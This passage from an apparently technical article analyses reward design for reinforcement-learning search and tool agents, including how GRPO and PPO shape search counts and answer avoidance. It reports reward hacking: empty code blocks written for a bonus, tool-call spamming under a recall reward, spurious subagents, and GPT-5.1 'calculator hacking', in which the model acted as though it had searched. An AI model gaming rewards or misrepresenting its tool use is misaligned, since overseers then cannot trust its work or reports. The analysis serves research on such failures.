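Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's redundant searches to its critic. Predicting a single score at the end of a long rollout is difficult, and they suspect that the critic's errors leave those searches unpunished. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also attribute REINFORCE's fewer searches to its lack of a baseline. This is less convincing, because their appendix describes a REINFORCE setup that samples five rollouts per question to estimate a baseline, as GRPO does, and the GRPO version made almost as few searches on general questions. The pattern also doesn't hold at every model size, since a 3-billion-parameter model settled on one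 search per question under all three algorithms.

Habits other than searching can spread in the same way, such as the use of reasoning tags in the collapsing run from the first section. In one rollout from the middle of that run, the policy was asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team, last made the playoffs. It wrote four blocks of reasoning before it searched, one of which contained only the wrong year, 2007. After the search, it wrote the right year, 2017, in another block and added an empty one. It then answered correctly, so the empty block received the same credit as the search.

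Tags had a correlation of 0.43 with reward, which is exactly the condition under which a habit grows. It is less clear how long the correlation lasted, because the main text describes a window of ten training steps before the collapse and the appendix describes one of 100. When Xu and colleagues trained with a prompt that doesn't ask for explicit reasoning, the run remained stable, and average EM was 0.422 instead of 0.403 for the larger model and 0.297 instead of 0.289 for the smaller one.

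### How the search engine affects the number of searches

The value of another search depends on what the search engine returns. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO on four search engines: one that returned random passages, BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and two versions of E5, which compares meanings, using either exact or faster approximate search.

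| Search engine | Average retrieval recall | Average EM | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Soon avoided |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Rose gradually |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Moderate |

Random passages can't make a correct answer more likely, and searching for them uses up turns, so it was sensible for the policy to stop searching. It still answered 49.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory. With BM25, one query often misses the right passage, but another with different words may find it. Because the reward doesn't penalize extra searches, it makes sense to keep trying. This is inefficient, but it would be unfair to call it reward hacking, since the extra searches compensate for a poor search engine.

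BM25 was the stronger engine on some question sets. The agent trained with it scored higher than the one trained with approximate E5 on both HotpotQA (0.404 against 0.372) and 2Wiki (0.370 against 0.287). Recall was also higher with BM25 on both sets.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues also switched search engines after training. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 0.280 when tested with BM25 and 0.496 with Google. The agent trained with exact E5 scored 0.312 with BM25 and 0.560 with Google. Accuracy depended much more on the engine used at test time than on the one used in training.

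The number of searches may adapt less readily. *DeepStress* (2026) made the documents returned to trained agents less relevant, less trustworthy or less factual. Most specialised open-weight agents made few searches and barely changed that number. Search-R1 was an exception only on HotpotQA when none of the documents were relevant. Agents based on GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at high reasoning effort. The number of searches the specialised agents make seems to depend more on their training than on the results they get.

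Like the random engine, the standard training setup often can't return the evidence a question needs. Zhao and colleagues compared their 9,000 training questions with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of this research uses, and found that the annotated evidence for 3,321 of them was missing. Under the Search-R1 reward, the policy still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. When the rollouts on a question are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and there is no training signal. This was true of 831 questions that the policy answered correctly in every rollout. The other 866, roughly a tenth of the training set, had a mixture of right and wrong answers, so training rewarded what were probably guesses from memory.

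Some of these answers may appear in passages that the annotators didn't list, so not all 866 are necessarily guesses. Still, adding the missing documents during training raised EM by 2 to 6 points, depending on the method. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the affected questions from the training data, the choice of corpus made a difference of about one point at most. The gain doesn't show how much of the harm came from the policy searching less, but rewarding answers given without evidence weakens the incentive to search.

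### Failed rollouts push down useful searches

Most rollouts on a hard question fail, and even their good queries get negative credit, but this suppresses searching only if the wrong rollouts contain more searches on average than the correct ones. If two of five rollouts are correct and all five contain two searches, the positive credit (four searches at +1.22) and the negative credit (six at −0.82) cancel.

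*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the exact condition. It adds up the advantages of all the tokens in tool calls and divides the sum by the number of tokens that the policy wrote. Let a share $q$ of the $G$ rollouts be correct. Under GRPO, their advantage is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and that of the wrong ones is $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If a correct rollout contains $m^+$ tool tokens on average and a wrong one $m^-$, the sum is

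$$Gq\,m^+\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}-G(1-q)\,m^-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}=G\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\big(m^+-m^-\big).$$

Dividing by the total number of tokens, $G\bar L$, where $\bar L$ is the average length of a rollout, gives the total credit on tool tokens:

$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\bar L}\,\big(m^+-m^-\big).$$

The fraction is positive when a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, so the credit is negative exactly when the wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens than the correct ones. The share of correct rollouts affects only the size of the credit.

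Suppose each of the two correct rollouts contains two searches and each of the three wrong ones contains three, with 10 tokens per search. The sum is 2 × 20 × 1.22 − 3 × 30 × 0.82, or about −24.5. If the correct rollouts are 200 tokens long and the wrong ones 300, the policy generated 1,300 tokens in total, and dividing the sum by that number gives a credit of −0.019. Training then pushes the probability of search tokens down overall, even if every search in the correct rollouts was necessary.

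This calculation gives every token the same weight. According to the paper, the released Search-R1 code does the same. The GRPO objective in the first section instead divides by the length of each rollout, so every rollout has the same weight. Searches make up a tenth of the text in each of the example's five rollouts, so their total credit would be zero under that objective. Equal weight per token gives long rollouts more total weight, and these are often the failed ones.

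The paper measured these quantities while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve maths problems with Python. Training used a variant of GRPO that counts each turn as a separate sample when computing the baseline, so the condition applies to tool tokens per turn rather than per rollout. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500. Wrong rollouts contained about 24 more tool tokens per turn than correct ones up to the peak, and about 122 more afterwards.

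Total tool credit was negative in 80.8% of the 500 training batches. When the researchers recalculated it with equal weight per rollout, it was negative in only 8.2% of those batches, so most of the negative totals came from the extra weight of long rollouts. Dividing by length has its own bias towards long responses, but here it would have reduced the penalty on tool calls.

Wrong rollouts contained more tool use partly because of retries. At the end of training, the model made another call in the next turn 89% of the time after a failed first call and 12% of the time after a successful one. The median text after the first call was 2,048 tokens long if the call failed and 107 if it succeeded. If a retry works but the final answer is still wrong, training makes the retry less likely, along with everything else the model did in that rollout.

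The model in this experiment kept using its tool even though its calls received negative total credit, but more of the calls failed. The share of rollouts with at least one call averaged 68% up to step 200 and 72% afterwards, while the share of calls that ran successfully dropped from 69% to 48%. A negative total doesn't necessarily make calls rarer, because it sums the credit on tokens that affect the network in different ways.

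There is some evidence that the negative credit did harm. The paper's remedy includes a correction that raises the advantages of tool tokens when their average is negative, just enough to bring that average to zero. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full remedy averaged 33.2% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 30.3% without this correction. In the same comparison, a model trained with ReTool, an earlier method, increasingly answered without using the tool.

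Long search rollouts probably also meet the condition for negative credit. On questions where the six agents compared by Liu and colleagues disagreed, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches on average than the incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that failing causes long searches at least as much as long searches cause failure. They compared different agents, whereas the formula compares rollouts of a single policy. If the pattern also holds within a policy, follow-up searches get the most negative credit on hard questions, which are the ones that need them. Early in training, the credit is more likely to be positive, because a policy that can barely produce a valid query will mostly succeed in the rollouts where it manages one.

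*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a sudden loss of searching in a system where a searcher works on subtasks and its reports feed into a final answer. The searcher was trained with a reward for the final answer and tested on 1,000 fixed questions. The share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% at step 400. Exact match (EM) fell from 26.0% to 21.8% between those steps, and to 19.2% at step 500. The system continued to write reports and answers. It recorded no searches across 20,000 test runs, yet 99% of them ended with an answer.

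The paper doesn't isolate the cause, and negative credit is only one possibility. The share of runs that reached a final answer rose from 64.8% at step 100 to 99.3% at step 400, so skipping the search may have helped runs finish. If so, training would have reinforced skipping because it gave the policy more chances to score, even though the answers were worse.

Abandoning a tool does not always reduce accuracy so much. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that answered questions about images stopped using its zoom tool during training and remained accurate. An otherwise identical agent that never had the tool scored 58.1%, 1.1 points less. This small difference may come from what the first agent learned while it was using the tool.

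Other policies struggle to start searching. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised for reasoning, and early on it rarely produced a valid search, so training had few successful searches to reinforce. Under PPO it eventually learned to search and reached an average EM of 0.344, compared with 0.434 for the general-purpose model, but under GRPO its training collapsed at 0.100. The amount of training data also matters. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on a single question never learned to search, whereas 100 questions were enough for stable search behaviour.

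### When no answer costs no more than a wrong one

Xu and colleagues found answer avoidance when they replaced the exact-match reward with token F1. They used PPO and the prompt without explicit reasoning, which had been stable under exact match. The training score dropped sharply, along with the share of rollouts that gave an answer, while the accuracy of the remaining answers stayed fairly steady. For example, a policy that scores 0.45 on the questions it answers scores only 0.27 overall if it answers 60% of all questions. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

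Their explanation is that a missing answer and a wrong answer both score 0, so the policy learns the simpler behavior of not answering. In a rollout from late in the run with stacked reasoning tags, which used an exact-match reward, the policy was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It found a passage that gave 1941 and then wrote "1941" in one reasoning block after another, without ever putting it in answer tags. The reference answer was 1939, so answering 1941 would also have scored 0.

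Under this reward, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than not answering. F1 also gives partial credit. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent skips decisions to minimise risk, but answering carries no risk when a wrong answer isn't penalised.

*EchoSpec* (2026) starts from the same equality but predicts the opposite, that exact match should train models to stop declining to answer. Its experiments support this. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model declined to answer 47% of the time before Search-R1 training. Within 100 training steps, this rate fell to 3–14% across three runs with different random seeds. The published Search-R1 model also declined less often than its base model on all seven standard question sets, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Declining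 in words differs from endlessly repeating a reasoning block, but exact match gives 0 to both.

The credit formula supports the same conclusion, because it holds for any set of tokens, including those that open an answer. Every correct rollout contains an answer, but a wrong one may not. If one of the three wrong rollouts in the group of five has no answer, the credit for opening an answer is 2 × 1.22 − 2 × 0.82 = +0.82. Training therefore favours answering in any group that has both a correct rollout and one without an answer. But if every rollout in a group scores 0, all the advantages are zero, and nothing stops the policy from drifting towards not answering its hardest questions. Xu and colleagues used PPO, which has no groups, so the calculation is only an analogy. Still, it suggests that answer avoidance is a symptom of training that is already breaking down, and that equal scores fail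 to stop it rather than cause it.

Exact match and F1 share the equality, so it also can't explain why F1 was less stable. F1 doesn't always lead to avoidance. Later sections describe an F1 run that ended in search spamming and a study of small models in which F1 training didn't collapse. Some F1 recipes score even more rollouts 0. For example, *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) multiplies F1 by a format score of 0 or 1, so a correct answer in a malformed rollout also scores 0.

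To discourage avoidance, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the F1 score if a rollout contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer. They call this reward F1+:

$$R_{\text{F1+}}=F_1-0.1\,[\text{no search}]-0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer after a search still scores 0, but a rollout that searches and never answers now scores −0.1. This creates a training signal even when every rollout fails. For example, if five rollouts failed under GRPO and one of them had no answer, they would score 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.1. The mean is −0.02 and the standard deviation 0.04, so the rollout with no answer gets an advantage of −2 and the others get +0.5. Without the penalty, all five would get an advantage of zero. Xu and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards within a group, so the penalty probably had a weaker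 effect in their runs.

The drops in the answer rate disappeared, and accuracy improved at both model sizes. The table gives averages over the seven question sets.

| Training reward | EM, 7B | F1, 7B | EM, 3B | F1, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The models trained on plain F1 did worse than those trained on exact match even when measured by F1, so the instability hurt performance more than the partial credit helped. The advantage of F1+ over exact match is less certain. For the larger model, F1+ raised average EM by only 0.007 and did worse on PopQA and Bamboogle. Using REINFORCE instead of PPO with F1+ raised average EM further, to 0.442 for the larger model and 0.331 for the smaller one.

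The two penalties were introduced together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The penalty for a missing answer addresses the observed failure. The penalty for not searching may rarely have applied, since the PPO version of the larger model already averaged about two searches per question under exact match. Still, it lowers the score for a correct answer from memory to 0.9, and the policy can recover the missing 0.1 with a single search, even a useless one.

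## How rewards for using tools are exploited

The F1+ penalty for not searching is equivalent, up to a constant, to a bonus of 0.1 for searching at least once. Other designers add such bonuses explicitly, usually because a policy rewarded only for correct answers has stopped using its tools or never learned to use them. A bonus can bring the calls back, but it also rewards calls that contribute nothing to the answer.

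### How a bonus changes the best policy

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ again be the chances of a correct answer without and with a search. If each search earns a bonus $b$, searching has the higher expected reward when

$$p_1-p_0>-b.$$

When each search earns a bonus, even a harmful search can raise the expected reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search earns 0.1, a search that distracts the policy and lowers its chance of answering correctly from 80% to 72% still raises the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.82. Every further search that leaves the answer unchanged adds another 0.1, until the rollout reaches its limit.

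GRPO can strongly reinforce extra searches even when the bonus for each search is tiny. Suppose all five rollouts for an easy question are correct, four with one search and one with three. Under exact match (EM), every advantage is zero. With a bonus of 0.1 per search, the four rollouts with one search each get a reward of 1.1 and the rollout with three gets 1.3, so the mean is 1.14 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The rollout with three searches gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Making the bonus smaller therefore weakens its effect only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

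### The condition for a harmless bonus

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when shaping is guaranteed not to change which policies are best. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any number that depends only on the current state $s$, which for a language model is the text so far. The guarantee holds if each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ earns the additional reward

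$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. For any additional reward without this form, there is some task in which no policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the old one.

The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma=1$ and a potential of zero at the end of every rollout. Over $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

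$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

All rollouts for a question start from the same prompt $s_0$, so they receive the same total, and the ranking of policies does not change.

A fixed bonus per search breaks this condition. A rollout with $n$ searches collects $nb$, and this would have to equal $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every $n$:

$$\begin{aligned}
n=0:&\quad 0=-\Phi(s_0),\ \text{so}\ \Phi(s_0)=0\\
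n=1:&\quad b=-\Phi(s_0)=0
\end{aligned}$$

Therefore, the only fixed bonus that meets the condition is zero. A bonus for the first search alone also fails the condition, because the calculation only compares a rollout with no search to a rollout with one.

A designer could fix the bonus by adding $b$ to the reward for each search and subtracting the total at the end of the rollout. But GRPO with an outcome reward sums each rollout's rewards and compares the totals, so the fixed bonus would cancel out and have no effect. It could help only with an algorithm that assigns credit to each step separately. In the usual GRPO setup, a bonus for searching either has no effect or changes what the policy is trained to maximise.

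Breaking the condition removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the policy will exploit the bonus. The size of the bonus also limits how much accuracy the best policy can lose. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected share of correct answers under a policy $\pi$, and $B(\pi)$ its expected bonus, which lies between 0 and $B_{\max}$. If $\pi'$ is best for the sum of the two and $\pi^*$ is best for correctness alone, then $C(\pi')+B(\pi')\ge C(\pi^*)+B(\pi^*)$, and so

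$$C(\pi^*)-C(\pi')\le B(\pi')-B(\pi^*)\le B_{\max}.$$

The loss could reach 30 percentage points with a bonus of 0.1 per search and at most three searches, but no more than one point with a single bonus of 0.01. Losses in actual training may exceed these limits, because training doesn't reliably find the best policy and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.

### One block of empty code

*DeepEyesV2* is a model that answers questions about images by writing Python code and searching the web. Before settling on its training method, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images. At first the model occasionally tried to write code, which was often faulty or failed to run. As training continued, it stopped writing code and produced short reasoning followed by a direct answer.

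Hong and colleagues then added a bonus for generating code. Early in training, the model wrote correct code that ran. Later it settled into writing exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. They call this reward hacking, but do not report how many rollouts ended up this way.

We would expect a single block if a rollout could earn the bonus only once. Comments are also an easy way to earn it, since they are short and can't produce a wrong result that misleads the rest of the rollout. Restricting the bonus to correct answers would not close the loophole, because an empty block in a correct rollout would still earn it. Proof-of-Use, a method covered in a later section, instead checks whether the agent used what its calls returned.

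Hong and colleagues dropped the bonus for using tools. They first trained the model on recorded examples from stronger models, keeping only those with a correct final answer and error-free code, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and format alone. The resulting model used its tools selectively, which suggests that the original difficulty was a lack of skill, something a bonus can do little to fix. If a policy's real attempts at code mostly fail, writing an empty code block is its most reliable way to earn the bonus.

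### Searching on every question, with or without a bonus

When a policy trained with a search bonus searches on every question, it may look like another case of reward hacking. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, which could search for text or images. Before training, they had the model attempt each of 6,549 questions eight times without tools. They labelled a question "tool-free" if any attempt was correct and "tool-required" otherwise. About 34% were tool-free.

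The main reward gives a weight of 0.7 to a correct answer, 0.2 to a decision that matches the label (searching on a tool-required question or answering a tool-free one directly) and 0.1 to correct format. One variant replaces the label-matching term with a bonus for any tool call. Another removes the label-matching term and gives 0.9 to the answer and 0.1 to format. A third, copied from an earlier system called MMSearch-R1, multiplies the answer's reward by 0.9 if the rollout contains any tool call. The table gives simple averages over five benchmarks.

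| Training reward | Questions with at least one tool call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 81.7% | 26.0% |
| Answer and format | 99.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer, format and bonus for any call | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| Answer, format and matching the label | 88.8% | 52.8% |
| Answer and format, with a penalty for any call | 81.9% | 47.7% |

The variants with and without the bonus for searching both search on nearly every question, and equally often. The bonus wasn't needed to produce constant searching, and the table gives no evidence that it increased searching. Yan and colleagues nevertheless call the variant with the bonus a classic case of reward hacking, because they take it to be searching to collect the bonus.

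The answer reward is the obvious candidate explanation, since it doesn't penalize searching. The format reward may also have contributed. The paper defines it as a reward for rollouts that follow the required syntax and issue a structurally valid tool call. Taken literally, this gives a small bonus for calling a tool, even in the variant that was supposed to have no such bonus. Every variant includes the format reward, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

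Accuracy was lower on all five benchmarks with the bonus than with the answer and format rewards alone, so the bonus might still have done harm. The largest gap, 11.7 points, is on MMSearch, where the test used only 171 questions. On the other four benchmarks the gap is between 1.1 and 2.8 points. It is hard to see how the bonus could have lowered accuracy late in training, because once all eight rollouts for a question contain a search, they all earn the same bonus, and GRPO subtracts it with the mean. The bonus may have lowered accuracy earlier, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Raising the weight of the label-matching term from 0.2 to 0.3 also lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 2.2 to 4.8 points, so gaps of a few points between these runs don't mean much.

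Rewarding the model when its decision to use a tool matched the question's label reduced unnecessary searching with almost no loss of average accuracy. On SimpleVQA, a set of short factual questions about images, the share of questions on which the model called a tool fell from 99.0% to 74.7%, while accuracy barely changed (58.5% and 58.6%). This method can still reward a poor search, because it scores only the decision to use a tool. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 200 questions labeled as requiring a tool, 78.5% needed outside facts, so on about a fifth of them the reward encouraged a search that better reasoning could have replaced.

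### Rewarding the right calls without charging for the wrong ones

Training can also reward only the calls that match a reference solution. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions with tools such as molecular-weight calculators and compound databases. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six calls, 3.15 on average, in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, one call looks up a compound's database number, and the next uses that number to retrieve the compound's weight.

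The simplest reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the policy made with the right tool and arguments. It didn't penalize other calls, and it ignored the final answer. An extra call could therefore only raise the reward or leave it unchanged, while answering ended the rollout and any chance of another match. The best strategy was to keep calling tools until the budget ran out.

Three other rewards used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's calls that belong to the reference chain. Suppose the reference chain has three calls and the policy makes 18, including all three. Recall is 1, the maximum. Precision is 3/18, and F1 is

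$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{6}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{6}+1}=\frac{2}{7}\approx 0.29.$$

A policy that makes only the three correct calls gets 1 under either reward. Dariani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each reward for 100 steps of GRPO, without first training it on examples, and tested it on 200 questions.

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Rollouts that ran out of budget with no answer |
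|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 over tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 over calls with arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 over tool names, plus reported values | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

The policy trained with the recall reward called the right tool for 98.3% of the reference calls and obtained 89.2% of the reference results, but fewer than one in five of its calls matched the reference chain. This is the clearest experiment on exploited tool rewards so far, because a single change to the reward removed the failure while the training setup otherwise stayed the same.

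The paper's average of 18.33 calls exceeds the budget of 16 that it describes. Its precision and recall imply about 15.7 calls per question, which would fit the budget, so the higher figure may include calls that the scoring left out. The policy made roughly five to six times as many calls as it needed, depending on which figure is right. The paper defines a repeat as any call to a tool that the rollout has already used, so repeats are not necessarily identical calls.

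The version of F1 based only on tool names still has a loophole because it treats the names as a set, so calling the same tool ten times gets the same score as calling it once. The policy didn't exploit this within 100 steps, and that run had the fewest repeated calls of any run. Repeating a call doesn't increase this reward, whereas under recall another call with different arguments might have completed a match.

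Adding precision stopped the spamming, but F1 over calls still doesn't measure the final answer. The Qwen model's share of correct final answers rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with that reward and no earlier training on examples. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on examples went through reinforcement learning, its F1 for tool choice rose from 94.8 to 95.9, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. That drop is 11 questions out of 200, which could be chance, but it is also what one would expect from a reward that has no term for reporting the result properly.

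A different kind of bonus can make an agent create needless helpers. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, introduces a system that splits a complex task into parts and works on them in parallel. An orchestrator, the part of the system that plans the work, assigns the parts to subagents. Kimi describes its reward as a sum of three terms:

$$r=r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

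The first term of the reward scores the solution. The second rewards the creation of subagents, because the orchestrator can otherwise learn to do everything itself. With only these two terms, it could raise its reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, which Kimi calls "spurious parallelism". The third term therefore rewards completed subtasks. This gives the orchestrator less to gain from idle subagents, although it could presumably still assign trivial subtasks that always succeed.

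The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of rewards for such systems. By the end, only the quality of the solution counts. This is a practical way around the shaping condition, because the bonus encourages the policy to try parallel work early but doesn't change the final objective. Habits learned from the bonus could still outlast it, since a correctness-only reward does little to remove a harmless but useless habit, as the previous section showed.

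### A reward with five terms

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, wanted to reward good searching as well as correct answers. His search agent had stopped improving under a correctness-only reward, so he added up five terms:

$$R=F_1+w_g\,G-w_c\,C-w_r\,D-w_a\,M$$

Here $G$ measures grounding, the extent to which the answer's words also occur in the retrieved passages. The penalties are $C$ for tool calls, $D$ for near-duplicate queries and $M$ for malformed calls. The weights $w$ set the importance of each term.

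The grounding term is the easiest to exploit, because an answer can come straight from a passage and still be wrong. In the Sydney Opera House example, "Australia" would be fully grounded if a retrieved passage mentioned that the building is there. All four added terms apply whether or not the answer is correct, so the policy can trade some correctness for higher scores on them.

That seems to be what happened. At step 500, the agent's average EM on held-out questions was 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but EM had dropped to 19.9%.

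Verma says the agent had learned to "search a lot", produce answers that looked grounded and follow the format. But his table shows about one query per question at step 1,000, which doesn't fit the claim about searching. Two of the reward's five terms also penalize searching, so an agent that searched a lot would have lost reward.

A more likely explanation is that the agent learned to search once and build its answer from the results. Suppose grounding has a weight of 0.3 and each call is penalized by 0.05 (both numbers are invented). A policy that searches twice, with an average F1 of 0.45 and grounding of 0.5, gets a reward of 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.50. A policy that searches once, with an F1 of 0.40 and grounding of 0.9, is less accurate but gets a higher reward of 0.40 + 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.62. On multi-hop questions, searching once would be under-search. An average of one query could hide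 heavy searching on a few questions, but it doesn't fit well with search spamming.

Verma's table shows that EM had already fallen seven points by step 1,000, although he dates the separation of reward and accuracy to step 1,302. The run collapsed at that later step, when its outputs became very long and ran into the length limit. He doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The run therefore seems to have gone through reward hacking first and then training collapse.

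Verma concludes that the structure of the reward caused the collapse, because raising the length limit didn't prevent it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the reward hacking. The second collapse shows that the original limit wasn't the only problem, but it doesn't show that adding the reward terms together was to blame. In a later comparison, Verma again trained an agent on a plain sum, and its performance declined but the run didn't collapse. The additive reward may have made a collapse more likely without being enough to cause one.

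Verma also argues that adjusting the weights only moves the exploit elsewhere. This is right in the sense that a policy can still trade some correctness for the other terms as long as their weights are above zero. But the bound derived above also applies here, with the gap between the highest and lowest possible sum of the added terms in place of $B_{\max}$, so smaller weights limit how much F1 the best policy would give up. Verma's own solution, examined in the next section, was a correctness gate, which makes the added terms count only to the extent that the answer is right.

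### Calculator hacking in a released model

Exploits of this kind have also reached users. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. As in the ritual search described earlier, the model makes a call that finds no evidence for the answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 lists this among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

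OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking and reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. The classification implies that some part of training favoured using the browser whether or not the model searched for anything. Neither this article nor the paper by Williams and colleagues identifies the reward responsible, so the case is weaker evidence about reward design than the chemistry experiment, where the cause is known. The case does show that a habit of this kind can persist through all later training and pre-release testing.

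Calculator hacking also persisted in later models. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade samples of real ChatGPT conversations, including the reasoning. Per 100,000 replies, they found calculator hacking in 11.0 from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4 (about one in 2,800).

The paper mainly describes a method for finding such behaviour before release. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before users encountered it. However, the method greatly underestimated how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and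 the real one.

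## Penalties and gates on the number of searches

Bonuses for tool calls encourage useless calls, so other designers penalize calls instead. A penalty can discourage useful searches too, because a model avoids it entirely by never searching. Designers have therefore made their penalties more selective, moving from a fixed penalty on every call to one that applies only when the model could have answered from memory.

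### A flat charge on every call

The simplest version subtracts a fixed charge $c$ for each of the $N$ searches in a rollout:

$$R=\mathrm{EM}-cN.$$

With $c=0.1$, a correct answer after two searches scores 0.8, a wrong answer after two searches scores −0.2, and a wrong answer without a search scores 0. A first search therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $c$.

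A search penalty removes pointless searches on easy questions, but it also discourages searching on the hardest ones. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.10, and the policy can't answer a question from memory but has an 8% chance of answering it after a search. The expected reward is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02 with the search and 0 without it. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by not searching, even though it can only answer correctly if it searches.

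*SAAS* compared a fixed search penalty with a reward based only on the answer. Under the answer-only reward, rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50, and eventually about half of all searches came after the agent had already found enough evidence. The fixed penalty cut searches sharply, but accuracy was lower than with the answer-only reward, and training collapsed around step 250.

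*SAAS* calls this reward hacking, and the fall in searches fits the definition, since the policy avoided penalties by searching less and gave fewer correct answers as a result. But the fall in searches doesn't fully explain the collapse. A policy that never searches can still answer from memory, as the agent trained on random passages did, so searching too little should lead to mediocre accuracy rather than a collapse.

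### GRPO cancels the size of the charge

Making the charge smaller seems the obvious remedy, but GRPO partly defeats it, just as it does with a small bonus. Take a group of four correct rollouts with 1, 1, 2 and 4 searches. Their rewards are $1-c$, $1-c$, $1-2c$ and $1-4c$, with a mean of $1-2c$. The differences from the mean are $+c$, $+c$, $0$ and $-2c$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2+c^2+0+4c^2}{4}}=1.22\,c.$$

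Dividing each difference by the standard deviation cancels $c$, so the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63 whether $c$ is 0.01 or 0.1. Training pushes down the correct rollout with four searches twice as hard as each wrong rollout in the first section's example, which had an advantage of −0.82.

The effect is worse when every rollout is wrong. With exact match as the only reward, such a group provides no training signal. With an ungated search penalty, four wrong rollouts with 0, 1, 3 and 4 searches get advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The rollout that never searched is reinforced most, on a question the policy has not yet learned to answer. A hard training set produces many groups like this, which may be why the fixed penalty in *SAAS* suppressed necessary searches.

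As with a bonus, the size of the charge still matters in groups with both correct and wrong answers. Suppose two rollouts answer correctly, one after one search and the other after four, and two answer wrongly without searching. With a charge of 0.01 per search, the correct rollout with four searches gets an advantage of +0.97, almost as much as the other correct one. With a charge of 0.1, it gets +0.58.

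Dr. GRPO, a variant that Verma used for his search agent, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. In the group of four correct rollouts, the advantages would then be $+c$, $+c$, $0$ and $-2c$, so a small penalty would have a small effect.

### Charging only for correct answers

A designer can avoid rewarding early surrender by charging only correct rollouts:

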